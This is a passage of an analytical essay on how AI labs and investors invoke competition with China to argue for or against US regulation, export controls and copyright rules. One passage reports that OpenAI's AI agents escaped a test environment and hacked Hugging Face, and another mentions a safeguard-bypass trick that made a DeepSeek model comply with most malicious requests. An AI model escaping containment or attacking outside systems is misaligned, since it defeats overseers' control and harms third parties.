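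Altman and Musk wrote constantly about their rival Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In a 2015 email, Altman reasoned that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from building AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk wrote the next year that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." So before Altman applied the argument to China, he was already saying that somebody would build AI and that the right people should build it first. Marantz says the enemy in Altman's Manhattan Project analogy was China when he talked about national security and Google when he talked about business. Altman may well have believed the general argument, but he could name a different rival depending on his audience.

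In January 2018, Brockman argued against racing in a reply to Musk, which he copied to Altman. He said OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, adapting a Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He also wanted OpenAI to give the government "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because he often heard that officials mistrusted what companies told them. Only months earlier, Altman had been telling officials about a Chinese project he had no evidence for. But Brockman made his points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", so he was thinking about OpenAI's image as well as its conduct.

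The papers contain more about money. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had not objected sooner to terms that could have given Musk control of AGI because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This is a rare first-hand description of motivated reasoning at a frontier lab. After nearly two years of working with Altman, they were also still unsure of his motives, and asked him: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?"

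Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* had already accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics* reports that a federal court ruled against Musk. The case was about OpenAI's structure, and both sides chose documents that helped them on that question, so the near absence of China from those documents is only weak evidence that the founders seldom discussed it.

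### Altman's appeals for cooperation in 2023 and his coalition in 2024

By 2023, Altman was speaking about China differently. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should license the most powerful models, and that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. On 10 June he spoke by video to a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He praised China's researchers, asked for their help in making AI safe, and argued that great powers had cooperated on vital matters even in difficult times.

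Altman had recommended an international body to American senators a few weeks earlier, so he was not simply telling a Chinese audience what it wanted to hear. But the cooperation he proposed was largely on American terms, since he had also told the senators that America's control over the supply of advanced chips could help it set the standards other countries would follow.

Altman was trying to persuade governments that OpenAI could be trusted to help write the rules for AI. He wasn't courting customers in China, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Biden administration officials told Farrow and Marantz that he used to urge them to regulate more heavily. An appeal to China suited that effort, because the usual objection to American rules is that China won't follow them. thezvi notes that OpenAI meanwhile lobbied quietly against bills resembling what Altman publicly asked for. That lobbying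 casts doubt on his support for regulation, though not necessarily on his wish for cooperation with China.

By July 2024 Altman was calling for a coalition against authoritarian AI. In a *Washington Post* opinion piece, "Who will control the future of AI?", he wrote that the only two options were a democratic version of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He recommended tighter security at the labs, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements, for which an agency like the one for atomic energy was now only one possible model. OpenAI itself needed the data centres and power. In February *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Altman wanted five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture. The opinion piece gave Washington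 a reason to help build this kind of infrastructure, and OpenAI used the same reasoning in its requests to the White House in 2025.

### Invention, rumour or a change of mind

The most damaging explanation for the 2017 claim is that Altman made it up. He had no evidence, he promised some and didn't send it, and his co-founders' surviving emails don't mention the project. thezvi has little doubt that OpenAI was seeking government money "under false pretenses". But intelligence officers were best able to check a story about a secret Chinese programme, so this would have been a reckless lie, and exaggerating something China had actually announced would have been safer.

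He may instead have believed a rumour. China was full of talk about AI that summer. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen in May, and the national plan came out two months later. Someone who heard second-hand that Beijing was preparing something enormous could honestly have called it a Manhattan Project. The New Yorker dates the first meeting only to the summer, so it may have come before the plan, in which case a garbled rumour is quite plausible. If it came afterwards, Altman could have cited a public document when officials asked for evidence, but he offered only what he had heard. In either case, the rumour does not excuse his later conduct, because once officials had asked for evidence and he had found that he had none, an honest man would have stopped making the claim or said plainly that it was hearsay.

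He may also not have cared much whether it was true. In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who knows the truth and hides it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever serves his purpose without checking whether it is true. Farrow's impression of Altman is close to this. He told WNYC Studios that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment", and thought him more of a people pleaser than a schemer. Intelligence officials worry about secret foreign programmes, and Altman told them about one. Indifference to the truth fits the evidence from the meetings better than a planned deception or an honest mistake, so what he told the officials is almost no guide to what he believed about China.

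A change of mind could explain why Altman favoured cooperation in his 2023 remarks to a Beijing audience but called for a coalition in 2024. By then Chinese labs were releasing much better models, Washington had tightened its chip controls, and relations between the two governments were poor. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking developers in China who had been reaching its models through unofficial routes, and so lost some business, though probably not much. The earlier change, between 2017 and 2023, is harder to explain by new evidence. Chinese AI became far stronger in those years, so if Altman had sincerely feared a Chinese crash programme, he should have become more alarmed. He could have learned that the programme didn't exist, or decided that the danger made cooperation more urgent, but he has not publicly given either explanation.

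Altman's statements follow OpenAI's needs more closely than they follow events in China. He warned of a Chinese project when he wanted public money, appealed for cooperation when he wanted a part in writing the rules, and called for a coalition when he wanted data centres and electricity. But three statements are a small sample, and critics can easily find a commercial motive for almost anything a chief executive says. If he had warned about China in 2023, for example, they could have said that he was trying to escape regulation.

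## OpenAI's 2025 policy requests and the campaign against state AI laws

In February 2025 the White House invited ideas for an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's official archive, *Comments Received in Response to*. OpenAI's response, from its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and made five sets of requests: relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, wider exports of American AI, help with data centres and power, and faster government purchasing.

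If OpenAI was writing from conviction, its requests should follow from the danger Lehane described, and one or two might go against the company's interests. If the motive was commercial, we would expect a list of things OpenAI wanted anyway, with China given as the reason for each. But the officials reading the letter had asked how to keep America dominant, so even a company that seldom thought about China had reason to mention it.

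Most of the requests came from the Economic Blueprint that OpenAI had published on 13 January. The blueprint estimated that $175 billion in global funds was awaiting investment in AI projects, and that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. By March, Lehane was writing of "hundreds of billions". The blueprint appeared a week before DeepSeek released R1, so Washington's alarm over that model cannot explain why OpenAI was already using China as an argument. Lehane called R1 "at best on par with several US models", and treated it mainly as a sign that the American lead was shrinking.

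### Relief from state laws

Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed that AI companies share information with the federal government and let it test their models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption, and Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that it would take an act of Congress. His example of a state rule was SB 1047, a California safety-testing bill that the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

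The argument about China is that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is true of laws that bind developers, since California can fine OpenAI but can do little to a lab in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. It is much less true of laws that bind users. Under a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a hospital that uses a Chinese model to make decisions about patients has the same duties as one that uses ChatGPT. Lehane was also counting bills, most of which never become law.

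Lehane's argument supports, at most, having one set of rules for the whole country, which a strict federal law would provide just as well as a lax one. He asked for a voluntary federal scheme that would exempt participating companies from state law. To justify that, he needed to show that safety rules themselves slow American labs enough to matter, but he gave no estimate of the slowdown. Under his proposal, OpenAI would have spent less on lawyers and faced fewer lawsuits whether or not China was gaining on the United States.

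### Training on copyrighted work

Lehane used his strongest language about copyright. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." Fair use is an American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment. OpenAI had an urgent interest in it because *The New York Times* had sued the company in December 2023 for training on the newspaper's articles. Lehane also asked the government to monitor "ongoing litigation" and weigh in where it saw important principles at risk.

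The argument for having American law treat training as fair use is that Chinese labs will train on everything they can get, and because more data makes better models, American labs that cannot use the same data will fall behind.

The first two steps are broadly right. Chinese rules have formally required AI services to respect intellectual property in their training data since 2023, so access is not quite "unfettered", but few people expect Beijing to hold back its labs to protect foreign publishers. The third step is also reasonable. The last one doesn't follow, because American labs can get access to the text by paying for it, as OpenAI was already doing with several publishers, including News Corp and Axel Springer. Competition from China may show that the United States needs its labs to have access to books and newspapers, but it doesn't show that authors should bear the cost.

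A better argument for fair use is that no company could find and bargain with the millions of people who own text on the internet. Google made this point in its own response, complaining of "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with rights holders. But this argument doesn't depend on China, and Congress could also address the problem by letting companies use any text for a fixed fee.

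Anthropic's experience suggests that an American lab can survive a large copyright bill. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and its models have since topped the rankings. The settlement covered roughly half a million books, so it is a poor guide to what paying for the whole internet would cost. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that America will lose the AI race if its labs have to pay for copyrighted work.

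Lehane's argument would also justify dropping any law that Chinese competitors ignore, including laws OpenAI wants to keep. In the same letter he complained that the Communist Party treats violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw". OpenAI also objects to distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. The competitor could reply, as Lehane did about books, that its model only learns patterns from the material.

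Trump took up the copyright argument when he launched the finished plan in July 2025, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book, and that China was not doing so. The plan itself did not address copyright.

### Exports, power and government contracts

The China argument fits OpenAI's export proposals best if winning means gaining market share. Lehane wanted to sort countries into three tiers, with China and a few of its partners in the bottom one, cut off from American AI. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" would enter the top tier, where Washington would remove its caps on how much computing power they could buy. He used a sales term, "total addressable market", for the whole world except China and its allies, and wanted the government to help as many of those countries as possible commit to American systems. Someone more worried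 about China reaching superintelligence first would notice that chips sold more freely abroad are easier to smuggle into China. OpenAI stood to gain new markets without losing its existing ones, since it did not offer its products in China.

On infrastructure, Lehane asked for faster approval of power lines and pipelines, special zones with exemptions from environmental review, and priority for data centres when transformers and gas turbines are scarce. He also wanted tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees. China adds power plants much faster than the United States, and an American transmission line can take ten years or more to finish, so the case for quicker permits is sound.

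The case for public credit is weaker. Lehane's own claim that investors already have hundreds of billions of dollars waiting undercuts it, because such investors should not need the government to share the risk. A fund that decided against an American data centre would also be unlikely to put the money into projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". Public credit would clearly serve OpenAI's own interest. By October 2026 the company had promised to spend about $750 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of an interview Altman gave to Politico. If OpenAI borrowed half of that, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save it almost $4 billion a year. The request became awkward in November 2025, when Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, after its finance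 chief had drawn heavy criticism for speaking of a federal "backstop".

The letter's China argument for government adoption of AI is one sentence in the summary, about Beijing's "ambitious targets" for using AI in its administration, security services and army. The chapter on adoption doesn't mention China and mainly complains that security approval for government software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. This complaint is reasonable, and civil servants would benefit from better tools even if China had none. One test OpenAI suggested for fast approval was whether a supplier has its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, which OpenAI would pass easily and most smaller suppliers would fail. Lehane also asked for public money to build models trained on classified data.

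Almost nothing in the five sets of requests would cost OpenAI money. The most expensive request is probably for security standards for data centres abroad, which OpenAI would have needed anyway to protect its models from theft.

### What Anthropic and Google asked for

Anthropic and Google responded to the same call, so their responses show what a lab could ask for while mentioning China less. The counts below include every use of "China", "Chinese", "PRC" and "CCP" in the main text of each response, excluding links and footnotes.

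| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to China | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Length in pages | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| References per page | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| State AI laws | Override rules on frontier models | No request | Override rules on frontier models |
| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | No request | Protect training as fair use |
| Export controls | Keep China out, sell more elsewhere | Tighten | Lighten the burden on American cloud firms |
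| Safety testing | Voluntary | Build federal capacity, require tests if the evidence calls for them | Voluntary |

Google is the most useful comparison because it had similar commercial interests to OpenAI and made similar requests, but did not use China to justify them. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted text. The response mentions China only twice, both times in connection with patents, and refers to a "global AI competition" without naming the competitor. Google's blog post about the response does not mention China. OpenAI's staff may have worried more about China. But Google could also pay for its data centres out of advertising profits, and it had less need to persuade Washington that building them was a national emergency.

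The count understates Anthropic's concern about China, because Anthropic (2025) wrote repeatedly of "adversaries" and hoped that America would remain "dominant over China". Most of its references to China concern chips or Chinese models, so it used China mainly as an argument for export controls, where the connection is direct.

Anthropic also asked for policies that would benefit it commercially. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It proposed that the government identify "every instance" where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and give them AI to help, which would create an enormous market for products like Claude. But it did not ask for exemption from state laws, and it asked for nothing on copyright, although authors and music publishers were already suing it. It also said that developers like itself should have to test their models if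 evidence emerged of critical risks to national security. Anthropic was already running such tests and some competitors did less, so this was a small burden to volunteer for.

The finished plan gave all three companies something. It promised faster permits and more government use of AI, and discouraged states from regulating AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed many of the recommendations as matching the company's own and called again for strict export controls and transparency rules.

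### Altman on licensing, from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Altman asked senators to license the most powerful models. On 8 May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He wanted a single, light federal framework, saying he couldn't imagine how OpenAI would comply with fifty different sets of rules. He also said that America's lead over China was not large.

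The two positions are close to opposites, since a licence is a form of government approval. Altman could have sincerely changed his mind, because ChatGPT had done less damage in two years than many people feared and Chinese models had improved a great deal. But China was already the usual objection to regulation in 2023, and he argued for licences anyway. The politics in Washington had also changed. The Biden administration had wanted to hear that AI companies would accept rules, while Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, wanted to hear that rules would help China.

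Each position also suited OpenAI's business. In 2023 it was well ahead, and licensing would have been a heavier burden on start-ups trying to catch up. In 2025 OpenAI would have had to wait for approval itself. Congress was an easy place to make either case. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Their objections to some kinds of regulation ranged from calling them infeasible to calling them anti-American.

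By the autumn of 2026 Altman had moved partway back toward supporting regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI was supporting two bipartisan bills that would force labs to accept independent audits. Its support followed its admission in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the software company Hugging Face. In the Politico interview, Altman accepted limits and tests for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind them, even if some bad things happened as a result. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation as still wide.

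Altman also told Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best internal model of any Chinese company. He can't have seen those Chinese models, but if he believes this, he has less reason to think that audits would give China the lead. In March 2025, when OpenAI wanted exemption from state rules, Lehane had written that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Chinese labs have kept improving since then. The hacking incident explains OpenAI's new attitude to audits better than China does, which suggests that China was never the main consideration.

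### Advertising against state laws

Companies and investors were already citing China to oppose state AI laws before Lehane's letter. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid in 2024 for a website, stopsb1047.com, that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to write to their representatives.

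The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so very few of the start-ups in which Andreessen Horowitz invests would have had to test anything. But many of them build on models that larger companies release for free, and they feared that those companies would stop. The website could have explained this commercial concern without mentioning China. The bill would also have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. In the firm's favour, Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in a 2023 essay, before the bill existed. But that essay was an argument against AI safety regulation, which his firm also opposed.

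Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because, he said, it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Meta paid for a similar campaign through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about protecting "America's competitive edge" in a race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. Meta had supported the group since 2020, when the group was warning that new antitrust laws would help China. Its use of the same threat against antitrust bills and then AI bills makes it more plausible that the group chooses its arguments to suit its sponsor's interests. Kelly has since made a similar argument against local opponents of data centres, claiming that Chinese propagandists were running a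 coordinated campaign to stop Americans from building them.

### Leading the Future and the money on each side

The largest campaign began in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would start with $100 million, support friendly candidates from both parties in state and federal elections, and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. In its founding statement, the group promised to fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million. By the autumn of 2026, the group had put $55.7 million into the midterm elections, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

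Brockman and his wife Anna were meant to match Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million, giving half in 2025 and half in 2026. They gave the first $25 million. The group told *The New York Times* to expect the rest in the first quarter of 2026, but it never came. OpenAI employees had attacked the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. In June, Brockman told them on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he had no plans to give more. He apologized for the trouble at work but, in the parts of the message that became public, did not retract anything the group had said about regulation or China. He had told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of its spending. In July, some OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

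The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to Tech Policy Press, so their political giving came to at least $50 million. That is weaker evidence of conviction than its size suggests, because it is less than 0.2% of the $29 billion that Musk's lawyer wanted Brockman to give back. The donations could pay for themselves many times over if they made strict regulation even slightly less likely.

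In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal. The distinction between company and personal support is important in law but less so for judging motives, since Brockman helps run OpenAI and his fortune depends on it.

In February 2026 Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and it opposes overriding state laws unless a serious federal law replaces them. It also wants tight controls on chip exports to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals, so donors on both sides could say they were helping to beat China. Anthropic's motives deserve the same suspicion as Brockman's. The rules it favours resemble what it already does, so they would burden its competitors more,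 and $20 million is about 0.1% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Its position carried some political risk, though, because the Trump administration wanted to override state laws.

Altman's own record on political donations is mixed. He gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and in January 2025 his eye-scanning company, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. In June 2026, after meeting Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that he would not donate in the midterms and wanted money out of politics. But he sympathised with those in the industry who did give, saying that AI companies had to be able to fight back if opponents used money to hold them down, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026).

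By October, Altman had concluded that the spending wasn't working, Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. He told Politico that pouring money into politics would not make people trust AI, and that too many people in the industry were not listening to the public's concerns. He no longer donated to any candidate, partly because OpenAI was doing more work with the public sector. Asked about Brockman's Slack message, he said he had not read it closely.

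### Abiri's case against deregulation, and the patchwork reply

All these campaigns assume that a country in a race can't regulate without falling behind. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doesn't dispute that there is a rivalry, but argues that giving up safety rules is not a way to win it, because the case for doing so depends on three assumptions he considers false.

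One assumption is that moving faster secures a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for that, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Deregulation would then mean giving up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts only months. This argument is persuasive if the contest is for customers, but it won't convince someone who thinks the first country to reach superintelligence wins for good, because a lead of a few months could then be decisive.

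The assumption that rules slow companies down is harder to dismiss. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and says environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But BYD is a Chinese company that also benefited from generous subsidies, and a rule that creates a market for electric cars is different from one that delays the release of an AI model.

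His best argument is that moving faster doesn't necessarily make a country safer. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is equally dangerous to Americans whether it comes from California or China. If both governments drop their safeguards out of fear of each other, both countries become less safe and neither gains an advantage.

The best reply to Abiri is that the country needs rules, but not fifty sets of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides figures for testing this reply, although its conclusion supports Abiri. The testing that the leading safety bills require might cost a large lab $25 million, while training a leading model costs $25 billion or more. People at AI labs thought that paperwork, staff and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, or $250 million. Later, tougher rules might raise it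 to 2%. At 2%, an American lab that could otherwise train a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one 9.8 times the size.

These estimates assume that a lab complies once. In the extreme case, all fifty states would require a different $250 million programme, for a total of $12.5 billion. That is half the cost of a $25 billion training run and would matter in a close race. But many states will pass no such law, others will copy California or New York, and a lab that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the rest. Five different regimes would add about 5% of the training run's cost, a nuisance for OpenAI but probably not enough to give China the lead.

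The patchwork argument is stronger for businesses that use AI than for those that train it. Astral Codex Ten grants that Colorado's law, which requires yearly impact assessments and gives people the right to appeal automated decisions, could discourage schools, hospitals and small firms from adopting AI. China hopes to win by using AI throughout its economy, so state rules could do the most harm by slowing adoption. Yet Lehane's request for relief from state law focused on rules about the security of frontier models. Those rules impose the smallest burden, and OpenAI is the company with the most to gain from relief.

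Astral Codex Ten also points out that some of the people who say safety laws will make America lose the AI race want to sell advanced chips to China. David Sacks, for example, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. On one estimate, chip sales on the scale under discussion would cut America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold, a far larger loss than any safety bill would cause. Sacks could answer that he defines winning as market share. But someone who considers a 1% delay from safety laws dangerous and the chip sales safe is judging the two risks by very different standards.

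### Whether the China argument wins votes

Politicians do use the China argument. Cruz said at an Axios summit in September 2025 that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety, shortly after he introduced a bill that would let companies apply for temporary relief from regulations. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* called the race "an all-purpose card" that could support almost any position. But Cruz and the companies already agreed, so his remarks don't show that the argument changed anyone's mind.

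In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Trump kept pushing to override state laws. In November he wrote that China would "easily catch us" unless a single federal standard replaced them, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. California and New York still each passed a safety law for frontier models that year.

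There is little public evidence about whether the China argument sways voters. Gallup ran the most relevant survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to outcompete China and was founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. About 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and only about one in ten preferred speed. A proper test of the China argument would present it to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half. Campaigns often run such tests but rarely publish them.

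Leading the Future's advertisements suggest that campaign professionals think other issues work better with voters than AI or China. The group's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The best-known advertisements against him had little to do with AI or China. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities, even though one of Palantir's founders was among the group's donors. Bores lost his primary in June 2026, though he faced strong rivals and might have lost anyway. By September more than a hundred Democratic campaign staffers were urging their party to refuse the group's money.

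## Anthropic's campaign for chip controls and its ban on Chinese-owned customers

Dario Amodei has argued for keeping advanced chips out of China more persistently than any other head of a frontier lab, and his company, Anthropic, says it has turned away paying customers for the same cause. If conviction explains what any lab says about China, Anthropic's record should show it. But Anthropic would also have good commercial reasons to take this position, because it competes with Chinese labs and sells no chips.

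### Amodei's position from 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei's earliest clear public statement on the subject is his July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). In it, he raised the question of why he was building a technology he considered so dangerous. He answered that AI would bring great benefits, that the best safety research needed powerful models, and that if Americans gave the technology up, they would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values." The testimony does not mention China by name.

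He asked the senators to secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, and to require safety tests before any new model's release. He said the supply-chain controls would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

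Chinese labs were no commercial threat to Anthropic in 2023, and Amodei was using foreign adversaries to argue for stricter rules on his own company, whereas most executives use them to argue for lighter ones. Both facts suggest conviction. But Washington had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, so he was supporting an existing policy. The argument also helped Anthropic justify building a technology it fears, on the grounds that a rival would build it anyway. A company in that position could easily come to believe the argument because it is useful, though the motive need not be money. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* describes how his father died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable within four years, and how angry he gets when people say he wants to slow AI down.

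Amodei had already applied the idea of a lasting lead to his commercial rivals. In a fundraising deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* made a similar argument about countries. The "entente" of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. It would isolate its adversaries until they preferred to stop competing and accept the same offer.

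Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build better ones and make the lead last. He wanted to ban the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that China could still buy. But he called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" and said he did not see them as adversaries.

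Dario Amodei's language has hardened since. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). In May Anthropic published its fullest statement, *2028* (2026), which describes one future in which democracies hold a commanding lead and another in which China is about even with them.

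Amodei has asked for roughly the same chip policy for three years, under two presidents, while Altman has changed positions. But Anthropic's commercial interest in that policy has also stayed the same, so Amodei's consistency could come from conviction or from interest.

He has also been careful about what he claims. Anthropic's May paper estimated the American lead at "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. It warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it did not say that Beijing has a secret AGI programme. An opportunist might have made more alarming claims, since officials respond to alarm.

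### How chip controls are supposed to buy time

Amodei begins his argument with chips because better models have mostly come from more computing power. China has plenty of talent, data and electricity, but it cannot make enough advanced chips. In the May paper, Anthropic cited an analysis that put the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study that found stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks closing the remaining loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

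A rough calculation shows where a lead of that size could come from. A lab with fewer chips can train the same model later, once better methods have made it cheap enough. If both countries improve their methods equally fast, then:

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly fall in training cost)

In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, having 11 times the computing power gives a lead of 21 months. If costs fall tenfold a year, the lead is just over 12 months. Anthropic's range is therefore about what one would expect if chips alone determined the lead.

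The same calculation overestimates the current American lead. Parrack's estimate of a 9 to 1 American advantage implies a lead of 19 months, and even his 3.5 to 1 advantage for a single lab implies 11, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of seven. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to Chinese labs smuggling chips, renting banned ones in foreign data centres and copying American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Another explanation is that following takes less computing power than leading and that Chinese engineers are very good. Amodei himself credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations".

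Better enforcement would widen America's lead over Chinese labs only if loopholes are the main reason the lead is small. At present Anthropic can explain either outcome, by crediting the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blaming loopholes if they keep up. Washington could learn more by closing one loophole, such as remote access to chips in South-East Asia, and watching whether the lead grows.

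There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs. Their executives say a shortage of chips is holding them back, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic believes these executives. It discounts the Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, since they probably hope to influence Washington. That is reasonable, because people rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, although an executive may blame chips for a disappointing model. The controls also have supporters outside the labs. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argued for them before the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream*.

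Anthropic then argues that an American lead makes AI safer, because a narrow lead forces American labs to rush, as Aschenbrenner also argued. It adds that governments hesitate to regulate when China is close behind, and cites evidence that Chinese labs take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

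But American labs also race each other. A two-year lead over China would do little to ease the pressure on Anthropic if OpenAI were two months behind. The lead helps safety only if something makes all the American labs spend the extra time on it, as the mandatory tests in Amodei's 2023 testimony might have done. In the May paper, Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and help for exports of American AI, but not for any such requirement, and in its hopeful scenario the American lead keeps growing. Amodei did propose compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, and in September he went further and proposed slowing development.

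The last step is that Beijing will bargain more seriously when it is behind. Critics think it could do the opposite. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and both end up arming. The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, makes a broader objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the strategy harms America's own security because the winner would have built something it could not control.

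The history of nuclear weapons supports the critics' view. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Amodei could reply that a lead in AI, unlike a lead in bombs, might grow by itself. But if Beijing believes that, it has even more reason to steal models, sabotage data centres or rush before the lead becomes permanent.

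### What Anthropic gains

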